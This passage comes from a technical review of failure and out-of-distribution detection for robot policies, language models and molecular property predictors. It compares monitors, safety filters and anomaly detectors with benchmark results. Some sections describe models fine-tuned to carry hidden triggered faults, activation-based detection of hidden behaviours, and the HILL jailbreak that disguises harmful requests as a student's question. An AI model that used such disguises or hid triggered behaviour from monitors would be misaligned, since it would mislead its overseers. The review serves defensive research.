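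The score often jumped at a visible event, such as the square slipping from the gripper. The alarms usually came before a successful run would have ended, while those from STAC, an older method, mostly came after that point. STAC samples 256 plans at every step and checks whether successive sets agree, which took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with 0.04 seconds for logpZO.

### VLA-FAIL: unfamiliar features or inconsistent plans

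Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, also avoid failure data, and their scores need no extra network. Their first score adapts the Mahalanobis distance to VLAs. The last layer of a VLA produces one vector, or token, for each future motion in the plan. Because the random starting noise would also change these vectors, the detector uses the same noise every time. It then compares each token with the mean $\mu_j$ and covariance $\Sigma_j$ of training tokens at the same position $j$, and keeps the largest distance:

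$$s_{\text{feature}} = \max_j \,(f_j-\mu_j)^\top \Sigma_j^{-1}(f_j-\mu_j).$$

Using separate statistics for each position raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.67 to 1.00 on a kitchen task with the smaller of two VLAs. This area summarises, across all thresholds, the share of alarms that are correct and the share of failures the detector catches. Random guessing would score the share of runs that fail, so scores can be compared only within the same task and policy.

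The second score measures how much the robot's plan changes. Successive plans overlap in time because the robot carries out only the first few motions of each. The detector divides the average disagreement over the overlap by the distance the new plan covers in that time, because small errors matter more in slow, precise movements. A disagreement of 1 cm counts as 0.25 if the new plan covers 4 cm, but as 1 if it covers only 1 cm. The detector then smooths the result with a moving average that gives the previous value a weight of 0.9, so that a single change of plan does not trigger an alarm. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold.

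Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL on six real tasks, with about 80 runs per policy. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for π0.5, a VLA with 3.6 billion parameters, and the average for the smaller X-VLA. STAC sampled 32 plans per step in these tests.

| Task | STAC | Plan agreement | Mahalanobis | VLA-FAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
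| Drawer | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Cups | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Kitchen | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Stacking T-shapes | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Mixer | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Average, π0.5 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Average, X-VLA | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Seligmann and colleagues argue that only the combination of plan agreement and the Mahalanobis score is reliable across tasks, but plan agreement alone had the higher average for π0.5 and practically the same average for X-VLA. Adding the Mahalanobis score helps mainly by making warnings earlier. Their measure of warning time combines delay with precision, so it can't be converted to seconds, and lower is better. With X-VLA, the combination averaged 0.19 and plan agreement alone averaged 0.22. With π0.5, both averaged about 0.31.

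The detector reuses calculations that the policy already makes, so it added only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step. It can miss a robot that confidently stops too early or ignores the instruction, because the policy's features and plans may both look normal.

### SAFE: learning from failures

*SAFE* takes the fourth view most literally. Its detector is a probe, a small network with one or two layers, trained on the VLA's internal features from both successful and failed runs. In the simpler version, the probe $g$ turns the features $e_\tau$ at each step into a number between 0 and 1, and the failure score adds these up:

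$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\bigl(g(e_\tau)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into that range. Training raises the scores in failed runs and lowers them in successful ones. One probe serves many tasks, and the hope is that failures on different tasks produce similar features.

The SAFE paper reports tests on simulated household tasks from two benchmarks, LIBERO and SimplerEnv, and on a real Franka arm. The arm attempted 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each. The table gives the AUROC, which here is the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one. Every column except the last shows results on tasks left out of the probe's training.

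| Policy and setting | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour (cosine) | logpZO | SAFE | SAFE, training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.589 | 0.695 | 0.529 | 0.735 | 0.727 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.838 | 0.846 | 0.831 | 0.804 | 0.901 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.743 | 0.703 | 0.732 | 0.733 | 0.735 |
| π0 (reproduction), SimplerEnv | 0.528 | 0.713 | 0.747 | 0.848 | 0.895 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.539 | 0.595 | 0.522 | 0.642 | 0.868 |

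The probe was best in three of the five settings, but plain distance scores did better in the other two. These scores also used the failure data, subtracting the distance to failed runs from the distance to successful ones. On the real arm, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.868 on training tasks to 0.642 on new ones. The developers suspect that the real arm's failures were too varied to share a pattern.

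Timing results in such tests need care. LIBERO ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs last longer, and a detector that only counted steps would look perfect. SAFE therefore cuts all runs of a task to the length of its shortest run before computing AUROC. People also marked when each failed run needed intervention, and the probe often raised its alarm earlier. With π0-FAST on LIBERO, it flagged 40% of failures after the first step, when the robot had barely moved, so it was probably detecting difficult tasks or starting positions rather than errors.

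The training labels may contribute to this. The probe learns from one label per run, so if a robot grasps a carrot correctly but drops it at the end, the good grasp also counts as failure. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) instead compare the most suspicious step of a failed run with that of a successful one, and train the detector to score the step from the failed run higher. They report balanced accuracy up to 11.7 points above the strongest earlier classifier. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) first train on automatically detected signs of trouble, such as frozen or erratic motions, then ask people to label individual steps in the runs the detector is least certain about.

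### A threshold that changes during the task

A constant alarm threshold works badly if the score naturally rises during difficult moments, such as a grasp. FAIL-Detect and SAFE therefore use a conformal threshold that changes over time. It is set from successful runs and limits the share of successful runs that cause a false alarm. A simple version has four steps:

1. Divide the successful runs into two groups, and use the first to compute the mean score $\mu_t$ at each moment $t$.
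2. For each of the $n$ runs in the second group, find the largest amount by which its score ever exceeds the mean.
3. Sort these $n$ excesses from smallest to largest, and take the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. Call it $q$. Here $\alpha$ is the acceptable rate of false alarms.
4. In operation, raise an alarm whenever the score exceeds $\mu_t + q$.

Suppose the mean scores are 1 while the arm approaches an object, 4 while it grasps and 2 while it lifts. In nine further successful runs, the largest excesses over these means are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.5. For $\alpha$ = 20%, $q$ is the eighth-smallest excess (10 × 0.8 = 8), which is 1.1, so the thresholds are 2.1, 5.1 and 3.1. A run that scores 1.5, 4.8 and 4.0 triggers an alarm during the lift. A constant threshold high enough to avoid alarms during ordinary grasps would have missed it.

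The guarantee holds because a new successful run, if it comes from the same conditions as the other nine, is equally likely to take any of the ten places when the runs are ranked by largest excess. It triggers an alarm only if it lands in one of the top two places, which has a probability of 20%. Because the calculation uses the largest excess in each run, this limit applies to the whole run, not to each moment separately. The guarantee does not cover how many failures the detector will catch.

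Strict limits also require many runs. With 20 calibration runs and a limit of 5%, the position is 21 × 0.95 = 19.95, which rounds up to 20, so the most unusual run sets the threshold. Seligmann and colleagues used 20 runs and warned that one outlier could make the detector miss many failures. They used constant thresholds because some of their tasks vary greatly in length, so it is hard to say what score is normal at a given second.

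### When conditions shift

The counting argument fails if new runs differ from the calibration runs. In the example, suppose different lighting raises every score by 1 without harming the robot's performance. The nine excesses become 1.2 to 2.5, all above 1.1, so all nine successful runs would cause false alarms.

Xu and colleagues saw a similar problem on their real robot. With thresholds calibrated on familiar conditions, some scores flagged nearly all successful runs that began with a crumpled towel or used the green towel. Many of these runs were slow or jerky, though, and they suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. Calibrating with successful runs from the new conditions helped, but an operator can't do that before the conditions appear. In *SAFE*, thresholds calibrated on familiar tasks produced more false alarms than intended on new tasks in three of five settings.

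Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, prepare the detector for such shifts by adding distracting objects to the scene, rewording the instruction or doing both, then running the policy again and recording whether it succeeds. They use these extra runs to train a SAFE-style probe and to calibrate its threshold. They test the detector under further changes, including new objects, different lighting and altered starting positions.

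| Policy and setting | SAFE, area | SAFECAST, area | SAFE, F1 | SAFECAST, F1 | Always predicting failure, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.327 | 0.447 | 0.713 | 0.753 | 0.527 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.594 | 0.801 | 0.859 | 0.873 | 0.831 |
| π0, real robot | 0.263 | 0.381 | 0.409 | 0.541 | 0.732 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.550 | 0.666 | 0.748 | 0.805 | 0.765 |

Rajaprakash and colleagues compute the area only from thresholds with $\alpha$ between 10% and 90%, so values below 0.5 don't mean a detector is worse than guessing, and the areas aren't comparable with the AUROCs in *SAFE*. F1 combines precision with the share of failures caught. SAFECAST scored higher than SAFE on both measures in every setting. But with π0 on the real robot, always predicting failure had a much higher F1 than either detector, because failures were common.

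The extra runs do not restore the guarantee, and Rajaprakash and colleagues do not assume that the runs match real operating conditions exactly. The runs help to the extent that developers correctly guess what will change.

### Planners that hesitate or ask

The same question arises one level up, where a system chooses a route or a sequence of steps. Filos and colleagues (2020) studied self-driving cars that learn from expert drivers. They trained an ensemble of models, each of which estimates how likely an expert would be to follow a given plan. In unfamiliar scenes, such as a roundabout for a car trained without them, the models tend to disagree. A cautious planner chooses the plan whose lowest score is best:

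$$y^* = \arg\max_y \min_k \log q_k(y \mid x),$$

where $q_k(y \mid x)$ is the probability that model $k$ gives to plan $y$ in scene $x$. If three models give one plan log-probabilities of −1, −1 and −6 and another −3, −3 and −4, the first has the better average, but the cautious planner chooses the second. The car can also ask a human driver for help when the models disagree strongly. An unfamiliar building beside the road makes no difference as long as the models agree on the plan, so the method responds to uncertainty about what to do rather than to novelty as such. It gives no warning if all the models make the same mistake.

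Ren and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to language models that plan household tasks. Suppose someone asks their system, KnowNo, to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. The language model lists possible next steps and gives each a probability, and the system keeps those above a conformal threshold set from earlier examples. If only one step is left, the robot proceeds. Otherwise, it asks for clarification. With probabilities of 0.48 for one bowl and 0.41 for the other and a threshold of 0.2, it would ask, even if it had seen both bowls many times. If new requests resemble the earlier examples, the remaining steps include the correct one at a chosen rate. Xu and colleagues point out that such work does not address failures in the motions that carry out the plan.

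Sinha and colleagues (2024) combined novelty and failure detection in two stages. A fast detector compares descriptions of the scene with familiar ones in a language model's embedding space. If something looks unusual, a slower language model assesses whether it matters and selects a fallback, while the robot keeps the safe fallbacks available. Others monitor the robot throughout with a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. Such a monitor can detect that the robot has put away the wrong cup, which VLA-FAIL might miss. But it is slow and tends to detect a failure only once it is visible. Park and colleagues report that their small detector was 13.1 points more accurate than one such monitor and more than 2,000 times faster.

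### Failures that nobody has labelled

Those who prefer novelty detection reply that failure labels cover only failures people have already seen. A robot can fail in many ways, and causing failures on purpose can damage the robot or its surroundings. Xu and colleagues mention an earlier project that needed about 2,000 extra runs to train its classifier. A detector trained on slipped objects might miss a robot that freezes, while one that flags anything unlike a successful run might catch both.

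In the available comparisons, detectors trained with failure labels do better on new tasks. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P^2*, trained detectors on three of six simulated tasks and tested them on the other three, for every possible split. logpZO, which learns only from successful runs, had an AUROC of 0.904 when training covered all six tasks but 0.634 on new ones. The AUROC of SAFE's probe, which also learned from 300 failed runs, fell only from 0.930 to 0.896. logpZO probably does worse because even successful runs of a new task look unfamiliar.

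However, these experiments hold out tasks, not types of failure. An arm may freeze or miss its grasp in much the same way on new tasks as on the training tasks, so the result doesn't show that SAFE would recognise a new type of failure. Its performance declined sharply on the real arm, where failures were more varied, which suggests that it might not. Deliberate attacks are a harder test still, because they can cause failures designed to escape notice.

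Some scores use neither failure labels nor novelty. FIPER's measure of scattered motions, which does not learn from failures or familiar scenes, had an AUROC of 0.793 across the six tasks and 0.843 on new ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues train a linear probe on successful runs to estimate how much of a task remains, and raise an alarm if the robot falls behind schedule. If successful runs average 100 steps, 40% of the task should remain at step 60, so an estimate of 70% gives a score of 0.3. The method had an AUROC of 0.78 on six real tasks. It can detect any failure that stops progress, but it can also raise an alarm on a slow run that would eventually succeed.

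## Whether unusual text is wrong or harmful: models that generate language

A model that generates text is more like a robot policy than a text classifier, because each token it outputs becomes part of its next input. Its operators also care more about the consequences of unusual text than about its novelty. They want a summariser to abstain rather than invent facts about an unfamiliar article, and an assistant to refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Detecting unusual text helps with these goals only if such text tends to be wrong or harmful.

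### Scoring prompts and outputs

A summarisation or translation model picks each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, rather than assigning the input to a class. When it is uncertain which token to pick, that may only mean that several words would do equally well. A detector can score the prompt, the output or both.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, compared such scores. Their summariser was PEGASUS, a language model that they fine-tuned on BBC news articles with short summaries. The obvious score is the perplexity of the output:

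$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\Bigl(-\frac1T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\Bigr).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the output. If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. Arora and colleagues used the perplexity of an incoming text, but this version measures how improbable the model's own output is under the model.

Perplexity is misleading because a model can assign high probability to a bad output. Given CNN articles, the summariser often wrote "All images are copyrighted", a stock sentence that can be highly probable. Its summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles tended to have lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles, so using high perplexity to detect the CNN and Daily Mail articles gave an AUROC worse than chance.

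Ren and colleagues therefore averaged the token vectors of the prompt or the output and computed the Mahalanobis distance to the mean of the training texts. They also proposed a relative distance, which subtracts the distance to the mean of general web pages to cancel oddities that would put a text far from everything. Suppose two articles are both at a squared distance of 120 from the training mean, but the first is at 150 from the web mean and the second is at 90. Their relative scores are −30 and 30, so only the second looks unusual for this task.

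| Score (AUROC) | CNN and Daily Mail | Newsroom, 38 publishers | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of output | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Mahalanobis, prompt | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Mahalanobis, output | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Relative distance, prompt | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Relative distance, output | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

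In an English-to-French translator, every score failed to identify legal texts as out-of-distribution, with AUROCs between 0.355 and 0.511. Nearly half of the distinct words in those texts also occurred in the training data, a larger share than for any other test set. The legal translations were among the best, so accepting them did no harm.

### When to abstain

Ren and colleagues tested whether the scores predict quality by asking people to rate 400 summaries from 1 to 5, a quarter of which were of BBC articles. They compared the ratings with each score using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Signs are chosen here so that a positive value means the score is useful. On the BBC summaries, the correlation was 0.256 for perplexity and only 0.053 for the relative distance of the output. On all four sources together, it was 0.300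 for perplexity and 0.385 for the relative distance.

The distance can therefore be used to identify unfamiliar sources, whose summaries are worse on average, but it hardly separates good from bad summaries of familiar articles. Perplexity has the opposite weakness, and its correlation with quality fell to 0.068 on chat dialogues. Adding the percentile ranks of the two scores gave a correlation of 0.415. A system that used this sum to decide when to abstain would drop chats and Reddit stories first. It would keep nearly all CNN and Daily Mail articles until it was abstaining on about 30% of inputs, even though the detector can identify those articles as OOD.

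### Averaging over tokens

Averaging a text's token vectors can hide anomalies, as *AP-OOD* shows with a small example. Every ID text has one token vector near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). All the averages are close to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate the two groups.

The method, also called AP-OOD, learns which tokens to emphasise. It keeps the language model frozen and trains only a set of directions $w_1, \dots, w_M$. For a text with token vectors $h_s$, it computes

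$$d^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \Bigl(w_j^\top \sum_s a_{js} h_s - w_j^\top \mu_j\Bigr)^2, \qquad a_{js} = \frac{e^{\beta w_j^\top h_s}}{\sum_r e^{\beta w_j^\top h_r}}.$$

The weights $a_{js}$ are larger for tokens that point along $w_j$, and $\beta$ controls how strongly. The vector $\mu_j$ is the same kind of weighted average over all training tokens. With $\beta = 0$ every token counts equally, and with as many directions as vector dimensions, the formula can reproduce the Mahalanobis distance. Training reduces the distances of ID texts, and a penalty stops the directions from shrinking to zero.

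In the small example, let $w = (1, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$. The two tokens of an ID text have dot products of 2 and −2 with $w$, so the first gets 98% of the weight and the weighted average is 1.93. Both tokens of an OOD text have a dot product of 0, so the average is 0. The squared distances are about 0 for ID texts and 3.7 for OOD texts.

For prompts to a summariser trained on BBC articles, AP-OOD had an average FPR95 of 4.7%, compared with 39.7% for the Mahalanobis distance and 27.8% for the best earlier method that used no outlier data. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, FPR95 was 12.9% with AP-OOD and 92.2% with the Mahalanobis distance. The advantage is smaller for developers who have a broad collection of other text. On the same news sources, Ren and colleagues had already reached an AUROC of 0.997 with a simple classifier trained to tell BBC articles from web pages, while AP-OOD reached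 0.975 without such data.

Translation remained difficult. AP-OOD's best average FPR95 was 70.4%, and perplexity came second with 77.1%. *AP-OOD* suggests that perplexity works better for translation than for summarization because a sentence has few good translations, so a model's uncertainty probably indicates a problem, whereas an article has many good summaries. Earlier results from Ren and colleagues do not fit this explanation well. On computing texts, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.343 in their experiments but 0.913 in *AP-OOD*. Each team trained its own translation model, one for 100,000 steps and the other for 2 million, so how well perplexity works may depend as much on the model as on the task.

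### Wrong answers to familiar questions

It is unclear what counts as in-distribution text for a general assistant, because its training data is vast and often secret. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues avoid this problem in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) by using no reference texts. They treat each choice of the next token as a classification in which every token in the vocabulary is a class, apply a detection score made for image classifiers, and average the score over the answer.

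One of their two scores, fDBD, measures how far the embedding $h$ would have to move before another token won. If the winning token $\hat c$ and a rival $c$ have logits $z_{\hat c}$ and $z_c$ and weight vectors $w_{\hat c}$ and $w_c$, the distance to the boundary between them is

$$D_c = \frac{z_{\hat c} - z_c}{\lVert w_{\hat c} - w_c \rVert_2}.$$

Dividing a logit gap of 3 by a weight difference of length 1.5 gives a distance of 2. The detector averages this distance over the strongest rivals and divides the average by the distance of $h$ from a central point. The other score, NCI, measures how well the embedding lines up with the winning token's weight vector. A low value of either score suggests an error.

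The tests used multiple-choice questions that need common sense (CSQA), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice algebra (AQuA). Liu and colleagues counted any incorrect answer as a hallucination, including arithmetic slips. The table shows AUROCs for telling wrong answers from right ones. SelfCheckGPT instead looks for contradictions between several answers to the same question, and these tests used three.

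| Model and score | CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SelfCheckGPT | 0.642 | 0.743 | 0.660 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NCI | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.744 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fDBD | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, perplexity | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, SelfCheckGPT | 0.602 | 0.762 | 0.709 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, NCI | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.782 |
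| Qwen-2.5-7B, fDBD | 0.725 | 0.772 | 0.782 |

The new scores add less than one millisecond per token and beat perplexity in every test. However, AQuA has only 254 questions, so gaps of two or three points there could be due to chance. At best, a wrong answer gets a more suspicious score than a right one in about 78% of pairs. Liu and colleagues also report that the advantage over perplexity can shrink on TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long.

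These results only weakly support inferring wrong answers from unusual questions, because the scores do not measure how unusual a question is, and school mathematics is hardly new to these models. The central point is where all tokens would have nearly equal logits, which for Llama-3.2-3B is the origin. When Liu and colleagues replaced it in NCI with the mean embedding of real CSQA training questions, the AUROC fell from 0.661 to 0.628, slightly below perplexity. The useful signal was the narrowness of the model's decisions, which fits the view that a detector should look for failure directly.

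### Trust the Typical: harm as a departure from safe prompts

Most safety filters learn from examples of harmful requests. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning only what safe requests look like and flagging everything else. Its detector, T3, starts from about 40,000 safe prompts taken from instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly. Three pretrained embedding models turn each prompt into vectors. These models are not fine-tuned, because fine-tuning would break up the clusters that pretrained encoders form.

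For each embedding model, T3 computes four features of a new prompt:

- Precision. Draw a ball around each safe reference prompt, just large enough to hold its $k$ nearest reference prompts. The feature is 1 if the new prompt falls inside any of these balls.
- Density. This counts how many of the balls contain the new prompt.
- Recall. Draw a ball around the new prompt, just large enough to hold its $k$ nearest neighbours among the other prompts in the test. The feature is the share of reference prompts inside it.
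- Coverage. This is 1 if that ball contains at least one reference prompt.

A density model trained only on safe prompts turns the twelve numbers into one score. Ganguly and colleagues tried a mixture of Gaussians and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the safe data. The table shows AUROCs on six of the 18 benchmarks. DuoGuard is a small filter trained on labelled safe and harmful prompts.

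| Harmful texts | Mahalanobis | DuoGuard | T3, Gaussians | T3, one-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval, offensive posts | 0.726 | 0.827 | 0.989 | 0.994 |
| Civil Comments, toxic comments | 0.623 | 0.879 | 0.925 | 0.968 |
| AdvBench, harmful instructions | 0.272 | 0.824 | 0.968 | 0.958 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.536 | 0.682 | 0.759 | 0.862 |
| BeaverTails | 0.252 | 0.853 | 0.728 | 0.608 |
| XSTest | 0.229 | 0.842 | 0.679 | 0.580 |

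Harmful prompts need not be unusual. In the Mahalanobis column, AUROC is far below 0.5 on three of the benchmarks, so the harmful prompts lay closer to the centre of the safe ones than most safe prompts did. A harmful prompt that begins "Write instructions for" has the same form as many ordinary requests. DuoGuard beats T3 on BeaverTails and on XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts use similar words.

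Much of T3's success on AdvBench may come from recall and coverage, two features that depend on the other prompts in the test. If many harmful prompts resemble each other, the balls around them are small and contain no safe prompts. In an ablation on four benchmarks, removing these two features raised FPR95 from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35%. A single harmful prompt among ordinary traffic has no similar prompts near it. In a live system that checks 32 requests together, the result for one user's prompt could also depend on what other users are asking.

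It is unclear what these FPR95 values measure. Ganguly and colleagues define FPR95 as a share of safe prompts, the reverse of the usual definition, but their numbers fit the usual one, a share of harmful prompts. For a test with 250 safe and 46 harmful prompts, they report 4.35%, which matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. If the usual definition applies throughout, the paper's claim of up to 40 times fewer false positives means up to 40 times fewer missed harmful prompts.

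### Source, rarity and harm

In most of these tests, the safe and harmful texts come from different sources. The safe texts are instructions to an assistant, while OffensEval contains social media posts and Civil Comments contains comments from news sites. A detector that only recognised social media posts would do very well on OffensEval. When Cao and colleagues used offensive and ordinary posts from the same collection, the best AUROC was 0.559. The gap between that and 0.994 can't be attributed to source alone, because the detectors also differ, but it suggests that the T3 test may be much easier.

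The same doubt applies to T3's results in other languages. With safe English prompts as the reference, the one-class version reached AUROCs of about 0.98 on toxic prompts in each of 14 languages. *Trust the Typical* interprets this as evidence that the signal of harm does not depend on language. But the test contains no harmless German or Japanese prompts, and Baran and colleagues found that a nearest-neighbour score detects foreign-language text almost perfectly, regardless of topic.

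Anthropic's hh-rlhf data allows a comparison within one source, because it contains pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. When the preferred answers were treated as safe and the rejected ones as harmful, every method had an AUROC close to 0.5, about chance. Ganguly and colleagues blame the data, since many preferred answers contain profanity and the two answers in a pair often differ by only a few words. The result still gives some idea of how well the methods detect harm when source and subject stay the same.

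The paper's example of harmful requests in ordinary language is HILL, an attack that rewrites a harmful request as a student's question ("I am studying chemistry..."). T3 detected the 46 HILL examples with an AUROC of 0.98, but they all share the attack's style, and the safe prompts all came from Dolly. Testing T3 on harmless questions rewritten in the same style would show whether it detects the harm or the rewriting.

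Harmless but rare requests have been tested even less. OR-Bench collects harmless prompts that assistants tend to refuse, and T3 did well on it, with an AUROC of up to 0.934 against 0.931 for DuoGuard. But for this test, Ganguly and colleagues replaced the general reference set with 3,500 of OR-Bench's own harmless prompts, so these requests were no longer rare. The published "over-refusal" rate of 22.2% appears to be the share of harmful prompts missed, since it and the other rates in the comparison correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of the 600 harmful ones but not out of the 1,500 safe ones. On another benchmark, WildGuardMix, Ganguly and colleagues counted every prompt with adversarial wording as harmful, even those labelled harmless, so flagging a harmless but strangely worded prompt improved the score.

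*AdaptiveGuard* separates unfamiliarity from harm. It measures a prompt's distance from known safe and known unsafe examples, and classifies the prompt as OOD only if it is far from both. A familiar attack is therefore not OOD even though it is harmful, and whether an OOD prompt is harmful must be judged separately.

### Unusual activity inside the model

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing inside a model, which can occur even when the prompt looks ordinary. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B a known fault. They fine-tuned the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. They trained detectors on easy questions with four Alice-like names, then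 tested whether the detectors could tell Alice-like from Bob-like prompts on hard questions with new names.

On five arithmetic tasks, AUROCs averaged over detectors were between 0.86 and 0.97 for both models. On questions about the population of cities, the average was 0.909 for Mistral but 0.494 for Llama, and on judging sentiment it was 0.488 for Mistral and 0.528 for Llama. Llama's failure to properly learn the faulty behaviour can explain poor detection on three other tasks, but not on population and sentiment, where it had learned the behaviour.

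Changing the detector rarely helped. The AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those of a score based on local neighbours, and at 0.99 with those of a score that counts newly active features in a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into simpler components. All three depended on how far apart the activations for the two groups of names were. With Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance detected the Bob-like mode rather than wrong answers. Its AUROC was slightly higher on questions where the faulty rule happened to give the correct answer (0.828) than on questions where it did not (0.790).

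EleutherAI, which ran these experiments, called the results discouraging in *MAD Research Update 2* and said it was giving this work lower priority. The detectors missed Llama's faulty behaviour even though it was unmistakable. EleutherAI's earlier *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* had reported that features based on causal effects inside the network did not consistently outperform plain activations. Methods that examined whole batches of test data did better than those that scored one input at a time, as with T3.

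*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) scores how much each layer changes the final token's vector. It divides each coordinate by its usual spread, on the theory that misbehaviour shows up in directions that normally vary little. Bolluyt and Comaniciu improved image detectors by discarding such directions, so whether to emphasise or discard them probably depends on the kind of anomaly.

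*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares the suspect model's activations with those of a second model instead of with a set of past activations. It trains this reference model to reproduce the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts. If the suspect has a hidden behaviour that those prompts never trigger, the reference cannot learn it, so the two models' activations should diverge when a trigger appears. They could also diverge on a harmless prompt unlike any in the training set, because the reference was not trained to match the suspect on such prompts either.

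## Whether unfamiliar molecules are the ones predicted badly

Chemists use property models to decide which molecules to make and test, and the most valuable candidates are often unlike anything in the training data. Scalia, Grambow and colleagues (2019) point out in *Evaluating Scalable Uncertainty Estimation Methods for DNN-Based Molecular Property Prediction* that predicting such molecules is often the goal, as in drug discovery. A filter that rejected every unfamiliar molecule would discard many of the molecules chemists are looking for. Novelty is a useful warning only to the extent that models predict novel molecules badly.

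### Strings, graphs and scaffolds

A SMILES string is the most compact way to give a molecule to a model. It writes the molecule's atoms and bonds as a line of text, such as CCO for ethanol. Transformers similar to language models process these strings. A graph neural network instead passes messages along the bonds and adds up the atoms' vectors to get one embedding. Other networks also use the position of every atom in space, which takes a lot of computation to calculate accurately.

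Chemists often compare two molecules using fingerprints, lists of zeros and ones that record which small fragments each molecule contains. Tanimoto similarity is the number of fragments the two share divided by the number that occur in either. If one molecule has 40 fragments, the other has 50 and they share 30, the similarity is 30/60 = 0.5.

A molecule's scaffold is its ring systems and the chains that link them, without the side chains. Phenol and toluene, for example, both have benzene as their scaffold. A scaffold split puts all molecules with the same scaffold together in either the training set or the test set, so every test molecule has a scaffold that is absent from the training set.

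Long before current OOD detection methods, chemists stated a model's applicability domain, the range of molecules for which they expected its predictions to hold. A simple domain might require a Tanimoto similarity of at least 0.4 to some training molecule. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (Gruich, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines a domain for a method that corrects predictions using the measured values of similar molecules. This domain requires that similar molecules in the dataset have similar properties and that the model's error bars are roughly right, so it concerns reliability as well as novelty.

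### New structures and extreme properties

Predictions are worse for molecules with new scaffolds. Gruich and colleagues trained networks to predict how strongly molecules inhibit CDK2, an enzyme involved in cell division, and hERG, a channel in heart cells that most drugs should not block. Switching from a random split to a scaffold split raised the error by 34% for CDK2 and 31% for hERG. The median similarity of a test molecule to its closest training molecule fell only from 0.77 to 0.63 for CDK2 and from 0.78 to 0.66 for hERG, because molecules with different cores can still share side chains.

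A molecule can also have an ordinary structure and an extreme property. In *BOOM*, Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025) define OOD by the property value. For each of ten calculated properties, they held out the molecules with the rarest values, mostly those at the two ends of the range. They held out 10% of QM9, a set of about 134,000 small molecules, and 1,000 molecules from a second set of about 10,000. They compared 15 models' errors on these molecules with the same models' errors on ordinary test molecules. The table shows how many times larger four models' errors were on the rare values, calculated from the published errors.

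| Property | Random forest, chemical descriptors | Chemprop, graph | ModernBERT, string | GotenNet, 3D positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-point vibrational energy | 20.4 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Heat capacity | 9.0 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Density | 7.3 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Gap between electron energy levels | 4.4 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Dipole moment | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 6.8 |

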